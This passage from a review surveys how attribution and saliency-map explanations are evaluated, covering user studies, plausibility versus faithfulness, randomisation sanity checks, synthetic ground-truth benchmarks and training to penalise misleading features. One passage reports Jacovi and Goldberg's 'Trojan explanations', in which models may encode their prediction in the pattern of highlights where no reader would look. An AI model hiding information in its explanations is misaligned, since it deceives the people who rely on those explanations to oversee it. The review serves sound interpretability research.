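On everyday pictures, the map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM, and neither was clearly better than no map. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the training pictures than with the confidence score alone.

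The results look somewhat better for maps when the researchers leave out the altered pictures and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in the everyday dataset. With this weighting, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right about 80.8% of them. People who saw the label and confidence score were right about 84.8%, and those who also saw a map did roughly two to four points better. But the map that did not depend on the classifier also helped, so the gain may not have come from learning what the classifier relied on.

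Nguyen and colleagues then correlated agreement scores with participants' accuracy, picture by picture. For Grad-CAM on everyday pictures, the correlations were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the share of maps with overlap above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both kinds of picture, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

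These correlations include only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, because the human-drawn boxes mark the object named by the true label. The right decision on these pictures is always to accept the label. The result therefore shows that people accept correct labels at similar rates whether the map fits the object well or badly. It can't show whether a poor fit helps people reject a wrong label, when a warning would be most useful.

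The researchers noticed that the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. If a model calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, a map that covers the bird gives the viewer no reason to doubt the label. Seeing pictures of real lorikeets does give the viewer a reason, because the bee-eater lacks their blue and orange pattern.

#### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin and colleagues used a different test of usefulness. Participants studied example pictures with the classifier's answers, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its answers on new pictures without seeing any maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

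$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ examples with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied the same examples without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means the maps helped people learn something about the classifier that they could apply elsewhere. Hiding the maps during the test prevents people from reading the answer off them. The researchers collected data from 1,150 participants and, after removing those who were not paying attention, analysed 242, 240 and 241 people in the three experiments.

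The first experiment repeated the husky and wolf problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. Grad-CAM scored 1.34, the best result in the study. After the first five examples, people who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no maps. In the second experiment, people learned how a classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and the best methods scored about 1.13. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people did no better with any method's maps than with no maps.

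Colin and colleagues measured each method's faithfulness by deletion, which removes pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the classifier's confidence drops. More faithful methods were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so.

Usefulness was more closely related to how similar the highlighted areas looked for the two possible answers. For the foxes, the highlighted areas were alike for both species. A map can highlight an animal's ears without showing whether the model's prediction depends on them being pointed or round. Human-like highlights have the same problem, because an annotator who marks the ears also leaves out which shape matters.

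Colin and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues' finding that annotation agreement predicts little, but they did not measure agreement themselves. Their husky experiment still suggests why agreement can be a poor guide to whether a map is useful. The classifier relied on snow and grass, so a map that revealed this would have matched an outline of the animal poorly. The maps were useful because they showed people background that people would not have marked themselves.

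#### Estimating how accurate a classifier is

Kares and colleagues got a more favourable result for annotation agreement. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, who might one day assess AI models at work. For each of 12 types of object, participants saw three pictures with saliency maps and estimated what percentage of such pictures the classifier would get right. They also predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly.

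Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like drawings of edges. Trust in the classifier and in the maps did not differ between the groups, but accuracy estimates did. They were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME.

Next, the researchers tested whether people made better estimates for types of object whose maps had better scores:

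| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation agreement | Better estimates | Better estimates | No clear relationship |
| Faithfulness: deletion | No clear relationship | Better estimates | Better estimates |
| Faithfulness: insertion | No clear relationship | No clear relationship | Worse estimates |
| Faithfulness: monotonicity | No clear relationship | Worse estimates | No clear relationship |

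Insertion restores pixels to a blurred picture in order of score, highest first, and records how fast the model's confidence rises. Monotonicity measures how closely the rise in confidence follows the scores. All three faithfulness measures are supposed to assess the same property, but they gave conflicting results.

An increase of 0.1 in annotation agreement, measured as the share of the map inside the box, was associated with an error about 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation. With errors of around 20 points, this is a modest but useful improvement.

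The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between the 12 types of object. If an object fills most of the picture, for example, nearly any map will fall inside its box, and accuracy for that object may also be easier to guess. With so few types of object, a handful of easy ones could produce the correlation and make it look more certain than it is. The agreement scores also didn't match how useful the methods were. People made the best estimates with Grad-CAM, which had the lowest average agreement (0.39), while guided backpropagation had the highest (0.44).

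This result doesn't necessarily contradict Nguyen and colleagues' finding. Kares and colleagues asked how often a classifier is right about a type of object, while Nguyen and colleagues asked whether it was right about one picture. Maps that consistently highlight the object could be a reasonable sign of a good classifier but give little help with any single label. The dermatologist who tested a melanoma model by looking through many images at once used maps in a similar way.

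### Benefits and costs across saliency-map studies

A broader review puts these mixed results in context. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from 52 publications. All of them measured what people did, not just what they thought of the maps. Of the 68 studies, 47 included a comparison without maps:

| Effect of saliency maps | Share of the 47 studies |
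|---|---|
| Some benefit | 55.3% |
| Some cost | 29.8% |
| No effect in at least one comparison | 70.2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. For example, one study might find that maps help with some pictures and make no difference with others.

Whether attribution maps helped people depended considerably on the task. They helped more often when people had to work out what the AI was doing, for instance by predicting its answers or finding a bias, than when people had to make a decision about the picture itself, such as naming a bird or looking for a tumour. The choice of attribution method and other properties of the maps had surprisingly little effect.

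Maps usually helped only with wrong predictions when people were studying the AI, and only with right predictions when people were making a decision about the picture. The second pattern would be expected if maps made people more likely to accept any prediction, since this looks like a benefit whenever the prediction is right. It is also more worrying, because a doctor or driver normally has to decide about the world rather than the model.

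Müller counted outcomes without weighting them by size, so a tiny benefit counts as much as a large one. She also included studies regardless of quality, and only about half of them reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. The percentages describe what researchers have found, not how much maps help on average.

### Highlights that let people check an answer

Plausible highlights can help when they lead people to evidence that settles the question. Someone who asks when a contract ends can check the answer in seconds if the system highlights the clause with the date. They don't need to trust the model or know how it found the clause. The true explanations in the cooking-video study helped in a similar way.

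One of the passages in the study by Pafla and colleagues shows how highlights can help or mislead readers. The question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included the words "posthumously declared", which come just before that phrase in the passage and seem to support the answer. But the start of the same sentence says that he received the title Khagan only after his death. Readers who start from the highlights and then read the surrounding text will find the mistake, but they may miss it if they read only the highlighted words.

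For this kind of checking, a highlight needs to show evidence that the reader can understand. Highlighting a dog's ear is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the ears of the two breeds differ. The highlight doesn't have to be faithful, because the highlighted clause proves the date even if the model guessed it. It also doesn't have to resemble human highlights in every detail, which may be why participants found it so helpful when the display simply marked the AI's answer in the passage.

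The benefit should also grow with the length of the text. Pafla and colleagues found no improvement from highlights in passages of up to 175 words, and they suggest this is because people can easily read the whole text. Highlights may save much more effort in a long report, but a reader who jumps straight to the highlighted paragraph might miss an exception ten pages later. None of these studies tested documents of that length.

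Müller mentions a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Saliency maps often don't let people do this, because they show which parts of an image influenced the model's answer but not whether the answer follows from them.

### From plausibility to testing

People can also check a model by changing something inside it and seeing what happens. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) let eight machine learning researchers and engineers do this and asked what they based their trust on.

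The model was CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down CLIP's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component responded to women and others to written text. For each component $j$, with activity $a_j$, the tool displayed an attribution score for the model's output $y$:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

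This is like an attribution for a pixel or word, except that it scores an internal feature. The tool also had a slider that let participants change the component's activity:

$$a_j' = a_j\,(1 + m_j)$$

Setting $m_j$ to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it. The tool then displays the new prediction.

Participants had to explain two faults in the model. In one, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, the model predicted a lower-status job for a woman than for a man in a comparable picture. A participant might see that the "woman" component contributed to the prediction "nurse", switch it off, and check whether the prediction changed to "doctor". For each fault, participants first saw only the attributions and example pictures, and got the sliders later.

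Before they had the sliders, two of the eight participants expressed strong trust, both because the explanations seemed plausible. One said the explanation was "very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction". After using the sliders, the same person valued being able to change a component and check whether the prediction changed too. Six of the eight now based their trust on how they had seen the model respond.

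Only two people had relied on plausibility at first, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the group moved from one kind of trust to the other. Because everyone used the sliders second, after becoming more familiar with the tool and the task, Labarta and colleagues also don't attribute the change to the sliders alone.

All eight participants corrected both faults, though one corrected the first after four attempts without recognising what was wrong. The faults were easy to guess from the pictures, so the study provides little evidence of how well people would cope with a hidden one. It also didn't measure whether participants' trust matched the model's reliability.

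Still, switching off a component can reveal a mistake that a plausible explanation would hide. If the prediction doesn't change, a person has reason to doubt that the component mattered much, however sensible it looked. But the result applies only to the picture they tried. Three participants warned that correcting one prediction doesn't guarantee that the same change will work on others, and one of them wanted to see results for a full test set before trusting the method.

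## Tests of whether agreement shows what the model used

Agreement between an attribution and a human annotation can't by itself show what a model used. Annotators mark what they would use themselves, without looking at any model, so their marks are the same whichever model is run on the input. Switching off part of a network, by contrast, tests whether a prediction depended on that part. Agreement becomes informative about what the model used only with separate evidence that the attribution method is faithful.

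### Four cases

Correct predictions often don't reveal what a model relies on. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells zebras from salmon. The network could rely on anatomy (stripes or gills) or on habitat (savanna or river).

Suppose two networks correctly label a photograph "zebra", one because of the animal and the other because of the grass. The photograph is divided into 100 squares, and the annotator's outline of the zebra covers 20 of them. If every saliency map highlights 20 squares, a map with 16 of them inside the outline has an F1 of 0.8, and a map with 2 inside it has an F1 of 0.1. In the table, an unfaithful map is one that would look the same whatever the network relied on.

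| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the zebra | Highlights the zebra: 0.8 | Highlights the zebra anyway: 0.8; highlights the sky: 0.1 |
| Network relies on the grass | Highlights the grass: 0.1 | Highlights the zebra anyway: 0.8; highlights the sky: 0.1 |

For the network that relies on the grass, the faithful map has an F1 of 0.1 and a human-like but unfaithful map has an F1 of 0.8. A researcher who chose the attribution method with the higher F1 would choose the one that hides the network's reliance on the grass. A high score rules out only a faithful map of the grass network, and a low score only a faithful map of the zebra network.

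Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call this "the pitfall of plausibility" and set out the same four combinations. They expect an unfaithful map to score badly when the model relies on the object. Their own example of an edge detector suggests that this is too confident. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, so it would trace the zebra's outline for either network and could score well both times.

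### Models that don't reason as people do

The four cases would matter little if models nearly always relied on what people rely on. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested this with a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a document. With the full input, it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the documents and the answer options, the model still gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

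A person would need the question, so an annotator would probably mark part of it. A faithful attribution for this model might give the question little credit and therefore score badly against the annotation. Ju and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with human annotations doesn't discredit an attribution, and that researchers shouldn't use annotations to score attribution methods.

The experiment shows that people and a model can need very different information to choose an answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because it may have had two ways to reach the same answer. For example, one option may have fitted the document much better than the others.

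Wang and Wang used a model whose reasoning is known exactly. It is a linear model that recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, so each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. They drew a box around each digit and played the pointing game, which checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution falls inside the box. It always did. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every class. This raised the scores of all ten digits equally and left the predictions unchanged.

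| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions | 79.51% | 79.51% |
| Pointing game accuracy | 100% | 0% |

A perfectly faithful attribution can therefore fail the pointing game every time. The example is somewhat artificial, however, because the corner pixel adds the same amount to every digit's score and so doesn't affect which digit the model predicts. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted 7 rather than 1 would be right to ignore that pixel.

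Wang and Wang's other demonstration used networks with random weights. They altered photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until an untrained network classified 99.956% of them correctly. A trained network of the same design classified 72.230% of the original photographs correctly. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. Judged by agreement with human annotations, Grad-CAM would look like a good method for the first network and a bad one for the second. Wang and Wang consider that unfair, because the untrained network may have relied on patterns that people cannot see. They did not separately check whether the maps were faithful to the untrained network.

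### Keeping human judgement out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not ask people to judge an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. They say the test should also not rely on correct labels supplied by people, because researchers need to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. A test that compares attributions with human annotations violates both requirements, since annotations record human judgements about evidence for the correct label.

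Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning and acts on it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome, because the error has legal consequences and nobody has reason to suspect it.

Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, accept more of the right answers and perform better. Their trust would follow the system's accuracy, as it should, but the highlights would still misrepresent how the system reached its answers.

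In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine models that first select some words and then predict the label from those words alone. Researchers often call the selected words, or highlights, faithful by design because the part of the model that makes the prediction receives no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how such highlights can still mislead.

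In a hypothetical example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The part of the model that selects words has learned to imitate human annotators, but it has also learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It therefore classifies the review as negative and passes on the word "disappointed", which a person might well have marked. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. The highlight agrees with the annotation but does not show that the prediction depends on a prejudice about Iran.

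Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess a model's prediction from the positions of its highlights, without the words. For film reviews with two labels, where chance is 50%, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for one model and 54.2% for another. For news with four topics, where chance is 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time for three models. The models may therefore be passing on the answer through the pattern of highlights, which no reader would think to look for. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations. They acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the models use this signal, only that nothing prevents them from using it.

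Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to requiring plausibility as a way to get rid of highlights of this kind, which look odd to people. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, whereas a system designed for plausibility aims to persuade them that the decision is right. When the decision is wrong, they compare the two aims to an innocent mistake and a lie. They suggest that a model should instead predict from the full text, then select highlights and check that it makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the prediction, though other words may have mattered too.

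### Randomising the model

A test can show whether a map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change substantially.

They also trained a new network on the training data with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training data, but was no better than guessing on new inputs. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if the maps for CT scans stayed the same when a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

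| Attribution method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Maps changed |
| Grad-CAM | Maps changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Maps hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Maps hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients | Maps looked similar, but the signs of the scores changed |

A person looking at integrated gradients scores can easily miss a change in them. In the attribution map for one photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised many of the model's layers. The rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero when it took account of whether scores were positive or negative, but stayed high when it ignored the signs. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's structure remains visible in the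 scores. An agreement measure that ignores signs could miss the change too.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed were also the most similar to the output of an edge detector. In the study by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation had the highest average agreement with annotated boxes of the three methods. If its maps barely change when the weights are random, an untrained network would get about the same agreement score as a trained one. Kares and colleagues did not randomise their network, so this is an inference.

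*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics of these methods, says that a good method must pass both checks, but that a method can pass both and still give users no useful information. A map that changed at random with every new set of weights would pass.

Whether a method fails the test may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with only one of them determining the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. When a picture has a single prominent object, perhaps any map is likely to highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything.

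Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps from its own method, SplitLRP, before and after. The rank correlation between the maps was about 1.00, but their structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. The paper treats the check as one diagnostic among several because of earlier criticism of tests that start randomising at the output.

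### Data with known features

Randomisation can reveal that a map does not depend on the model, but researchers can confirm that a map is correct only if they know what the model used. One approach is to build a dataset in which little besides a known feature predicts the label.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) changes the labels on X-rays, which weakens the labels' connection to the original features, and then adds a watermark that predicts the new labels. A model can then achieve high accuracy only by using the watermark, so a faithful attribution should highlight it. Without the label change, a model might ignore the watermark and keep using medical features.

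Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compares networks that should rely on different parts of the same picture. Each picture combines an object with an unrelated scene, such as a dog in a bedroom. One network learns to name the object, and another learns to name the scene. An attribution method should assign more importance to the dog for the first network than for the second, even though an outline of the dog is the same for both. Yang found that some methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that mattered little.

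In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six kinds of shape had the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the label, and the test pictures used new backgrounds. Since the networks reached about 99% accuracy, any attribution to the background is an error.

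The correct answer in this test is an outline of the object, like an ordinary annotation. This is a fair standard here because the researchers removed the clues outside the outline. It would be a poor standard for ordinary photographs, where a bird species may always appear among trees. Even in the artificial pictures, the outline can't show which part of a shape a network used. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

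Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, address this by measuring what each part does for the particular model. They distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and use only the latter as the standard. Their starting point is FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. For each part $S_j$ of a bird $x$, the true importance is the change in the model's output when that part is missing:

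$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If a model gives the correct species a score of 0.90 for the whole bird, 0.40 without the beak and 0.85 without the feet, the beak's importance is 0.50 and the feet's is 0.05. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't entirely unfamiliar to the model. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the test judges attributions against what the model does rather than what it should do. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables, tested nine widely used attribution methods and found significant limitations.

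Removing one part at a time can miss parts that the model uses. If either the beak or the wings would be enough for the prediction, removing only one of them doesn't change it, so both get an importance of zero.

Different trained models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by pairing each artificial dataset with a handwritten model instead of a trained one, so the researchers know the correct attributions exactly. But handwritten models are much simpler than the networks people want to understand. *AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses fully artificial settings, acknowledges that they may look primitive beside real data and compares them to a laboratory where researchers can examine methods before using them elsewhere.

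### Faithfulness scores have problems too

For a real model on real data, researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the input, as DeYoung and colleagues do when they delete highlighted words. These tests don't need annotations, but they aren't neutral. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods for a model that classifies film reviews and changed only how they altered the text. Higher scores are better:

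| Attribution method | Deleting important words | Replacing important words with likely alternatives | Blanking out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method outperformed the others when the test resembled its own procedure. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg by using the words that could replace it, and HEDGE by blanking out the other words. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar the method being tested is to the test.

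Useless maps can also score well on some measures. Domeniconi and colleagues made a map with the same value at every pixel except two. It scored about as well as real maps on two common measures, one of which is how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only the highlighted areas. Two other measures correctly gave the map a low score.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe further difficulties with large language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A model may keep predicting the same sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses sentiment, because it can rely on what it learned in training. It may also change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same input.

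Because of these weaknesses, a single score can't settle whether a method is faithful, but they don't make annotations a better test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation to simplify the model and so fail somewhere. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input, rather than whether it is faithful in general.

### The case against using plausibility at all

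Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) say in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that researchers should stop using plausibility to select and tune explanation methods. In a review they cite, 62 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the other eleven.

Their main argument is that people need explanations partly to discover errors, biases and shortcuts, so an explanation should work like a critical reviewer. Scoring methods higher for looking sensible encourages methods that hide those problems.

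They illustrate the harm with a model that is right 90% of the time. Suppose a more plausible explanation method makes doctors accept another 5% of all predictions. If plausibility has nothing to do with correctness, 10% of these extra acceptances will be wrong, so doctors will accept wrong predictions in another 0.5% of cases. This calculation leaves out the benefit of the other 4.5%, which are correct predictions that doctors would otherwise have rejected. If doctors working alone are right less than 90% of the time, the extra acceptances improve their results on balance.

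Jin and colleagues answer this with a theorem, which says that explanations of this kind can never make a person and a model together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and the person with probability $h$. The person accepts right predictions with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and otherwise gives their own answer. If their own answer is equally likely to be right in every case, their joint accuracy is

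$$t = p\,a + h\,\big[1 - p\,a - (1 - p)\,b\big]$$

When plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the acceptance rates $a$ and $b$ are equal, and the formula becomes $t = a\,p + (1 - a)\,h$. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the larger one. With $p = 0.9$, $h = 0.8$ and both acceptance rates at 95%, joint accuracy is 89.5%, below the model's own 90%. If people still accepted 95% of the correct predictions but only 60% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy would rise to 92.3%.

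The theorem assumes that acceptance depends only on the explanation, but people also use their own knowledge, which is probably how some participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did better than either the model or people alone. To help people reject wrong predictions, highlights have to look less convincing for those predictions than for correct ones. Benchmarks give only weak evidence that they do. In the chest X-ray study, overlap rose only modestly with the model's confidence, and Nguyen and colleagues found that maps often covered the main object whether or not the label was right.

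Jin and colleagues accept that a plausible explanation can make people trust a single prediction more, but they deny that this produces lasting trust in the system. They think lasting trust depends on how predictable the system's behaviour is, including its mistakes. They argue that convincing explanations for wrong predictions make mistakes harder to foresee and may eventually destroy trust. This argument is based on general theories of trust, and testing it would require a long study of repeated use.

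They also question whether explanations must be plausible to be understandable. If a map highlights an unexpected part of an insect, a few words about the feature there can help a viewer see why the model predicted "bee" rather than "fly", even though the map's overlap with human annotations stays just as low.

### When agreement is evidence

Dembinsky and colleagues still count plausibility among the goals for explanations because it helps people accept and interpret them. Ju and colleagues concede that many attribution methods use no human annotations, so a match may reflect the model's reasoning. But the match could also come from the input itself, as it does with an edge detector, and the more likely that is, the weaker the match is as evidence about the model's reasoning.

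Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $U$ mean that the model uses the annotated features and $H$ that agreement is high. Suppose that $U$ is as likely as not beforehand, and that agreement is high in 80% of cases where the model uses the features and 10% of cases where it doesn't:

$$P(U \mid H) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

High agreement raises the probability that the model used the annotated evidence from 0.50 to 0.89. But if agreement is high in 80% of cases whether or not the model used that evidence, the probability stays at 0.50.

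| High agreement when the model uses the features | High agreement when it doesn't | Probability of use after high agreement | Probability of use after low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agreement benchmark alone doesn't show how often attributions match annotations for models that use the annotated features or for models that don't, because it doesn't separate the two groups. To estimate both rates, researchers would need models whose features they know, such as Yang's networks for objects and scenes. A randomisation test gives a rough warning. If a method's maps match annotations equally well on trained and untrained networks, the match is probably not evidence of what the trained network uses.

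The rates must also apply to the model in question. A method may separate objects from backgrounds well in artificial pictures but do worse on X-rays, where the signs of disease are faint and spread out. The starting probability also matters. If one in ten similar models uses the annotated features, high agreement under the favourable rates raises the probability that this model does to only 0.47.

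Agreement can show what the model used only if the other features it might have used lie outside the annotation. Highlights on a zebra's body can't show whether the network used the animal's stripes or its shape. The attribution method must also be able to produce highlights that differ from the annotation, which it may not be if its developers have tuned it to produce human-like highlights.

Agreement across more images isn't necessarily better evidence of what the model used. If an attribution method tends to highlight whatever object stands out, it can match the annotations in a thousand photographs regardless of which features the model relied on. Even a model that uses the annotated features can draw the wrong conclusion from them, like the network that located a truck with a snow plough and called it a pickup.

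### Low agreement as a reason to look closer

Even when nobody knows these rates, low agreement can point to a problem for someone to investigate. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them would learn to look for the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross, and users would probably call that a bad map, though it would reveal a serious fault in the model. Wang and Wang likewise argue that explanations should reveal such mismatches so that developers can correct the model.

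The mismatch could come from a flaw in the model or in the map. To investigate, a developer can remove the cross and run the model again. If the tumour prediction disappears, the model probably depended on the cross. If the prediction stays the same, the map may be wrong, or the model may have had enough other evidence.

This is a sensible use of annotations during development, when developers have annotated images and time to run further tests. Some high-agreement cases need the same test as the low-agreement ones, because an unfaithful map that covers the tumour would score well even if the model relied on the cross.

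### More than one valid annotation

A low score can also mean that the attribution matches a valid explanation that the annotator didn't choose. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that subjective tasks need several reference explanations. In hate speech detection, for example, people with different backgrounds and values can choose different labels, or the same label for different reasons. Comparing a model with only one reference treats one of these views as the standard. Their paper is about explanations that language models write for their own answers, but the argument applies equally to highlights.

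Suppose one annotator marks a slur in a post and another marks a stereotype in the next sentence. An attribution that highlights only the stereotype has an F1 of 0 against the first annotation and 1 against the second. If researchers merge the two annotations, the attribution scores below 1 because it leaves out the slur, although each annotator thought one passage was enough. If they instead score it against each annotation separately and keep the higher result, its F1 is 1.

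However, keeping the best result makes accidental matches more likely. If highlights unrelated to the model have an independent 10% chance of matching each annotation, they have a 41% chance of matching at least one of five. Suppose the extra annotations also raise the rate of high agreement from 80% to 95% when the model uses features that some annotator marked. Starting from even odds, high agreement would then raise the probability that the model uses such features to only 0.70, compared with 0.89 in the earlier example. Researchers who use several annotations therefore need to score random highlights in the same way to see how much of the improvement is due to chance.

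Some annotations also deserve more weight than others. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terms in an explanation may convince a layperson even when a doctor would recognise the reasoning as faulty. They recommend considering people's expertise when collecting plausibility judgements, and asking experts in the field to check which explanations are valid.

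## Methods that train for agreement with annotations

Developers can also train for a better match with annotations. The network that recognised zebras by the grass had a faithful map that matched the annotator's outline poorly. A developer can improve the match by retraining the network until it relies on the animal, or by training only the explainer, the program that draws the map, to highlight what people highlight. Either method could raise the F1 from 0.1 to 0.8, but only retraining the network could stop it from depending on the grass.

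### Penalising the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, retrain the model. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

- $L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_n \log p_n$ is the usual loss for a classifier, where $p_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $n$. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.
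- $L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2$ contains the annotation. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. To get $g_{nd}$, the method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all labels and takes the gradient of this sum with respect to that part. Because the term squares the gradient, halving it cuts the penalty to a quarter.
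- $L_{\text{size}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$ keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small, a common way to stop a model from fitting accidents in the training data.

The annotations mark the parts of the input that the model should ignore, whereas a rationale or an outline marks the relevant parts. Ross and colleagues chose this because a good model can have small gradients even on relevant parts, for instance when its prediction is already confident, so nobody knows how large those gradients should be.

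The number $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose such settings by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but that fails if those data contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large.

### Accuracy when the clue no longer works

In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. A network trained with a penalty for relying on the patch scored about 96% on the test pictures, matching a network trained on unaltered digits.

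In another, they joined measurements of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that each species always went with the same diagnosis. Average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

A third dataset contained small coloured pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, both of which were always correct. The network learned the corner rule every time until Ross and colleagues penalised it for relying on the corners, after which it learned the top-row rule. The penalty can therefore steer a model between equally accurate rules, so a mistaken annotator could also steer it away from a useful feature.

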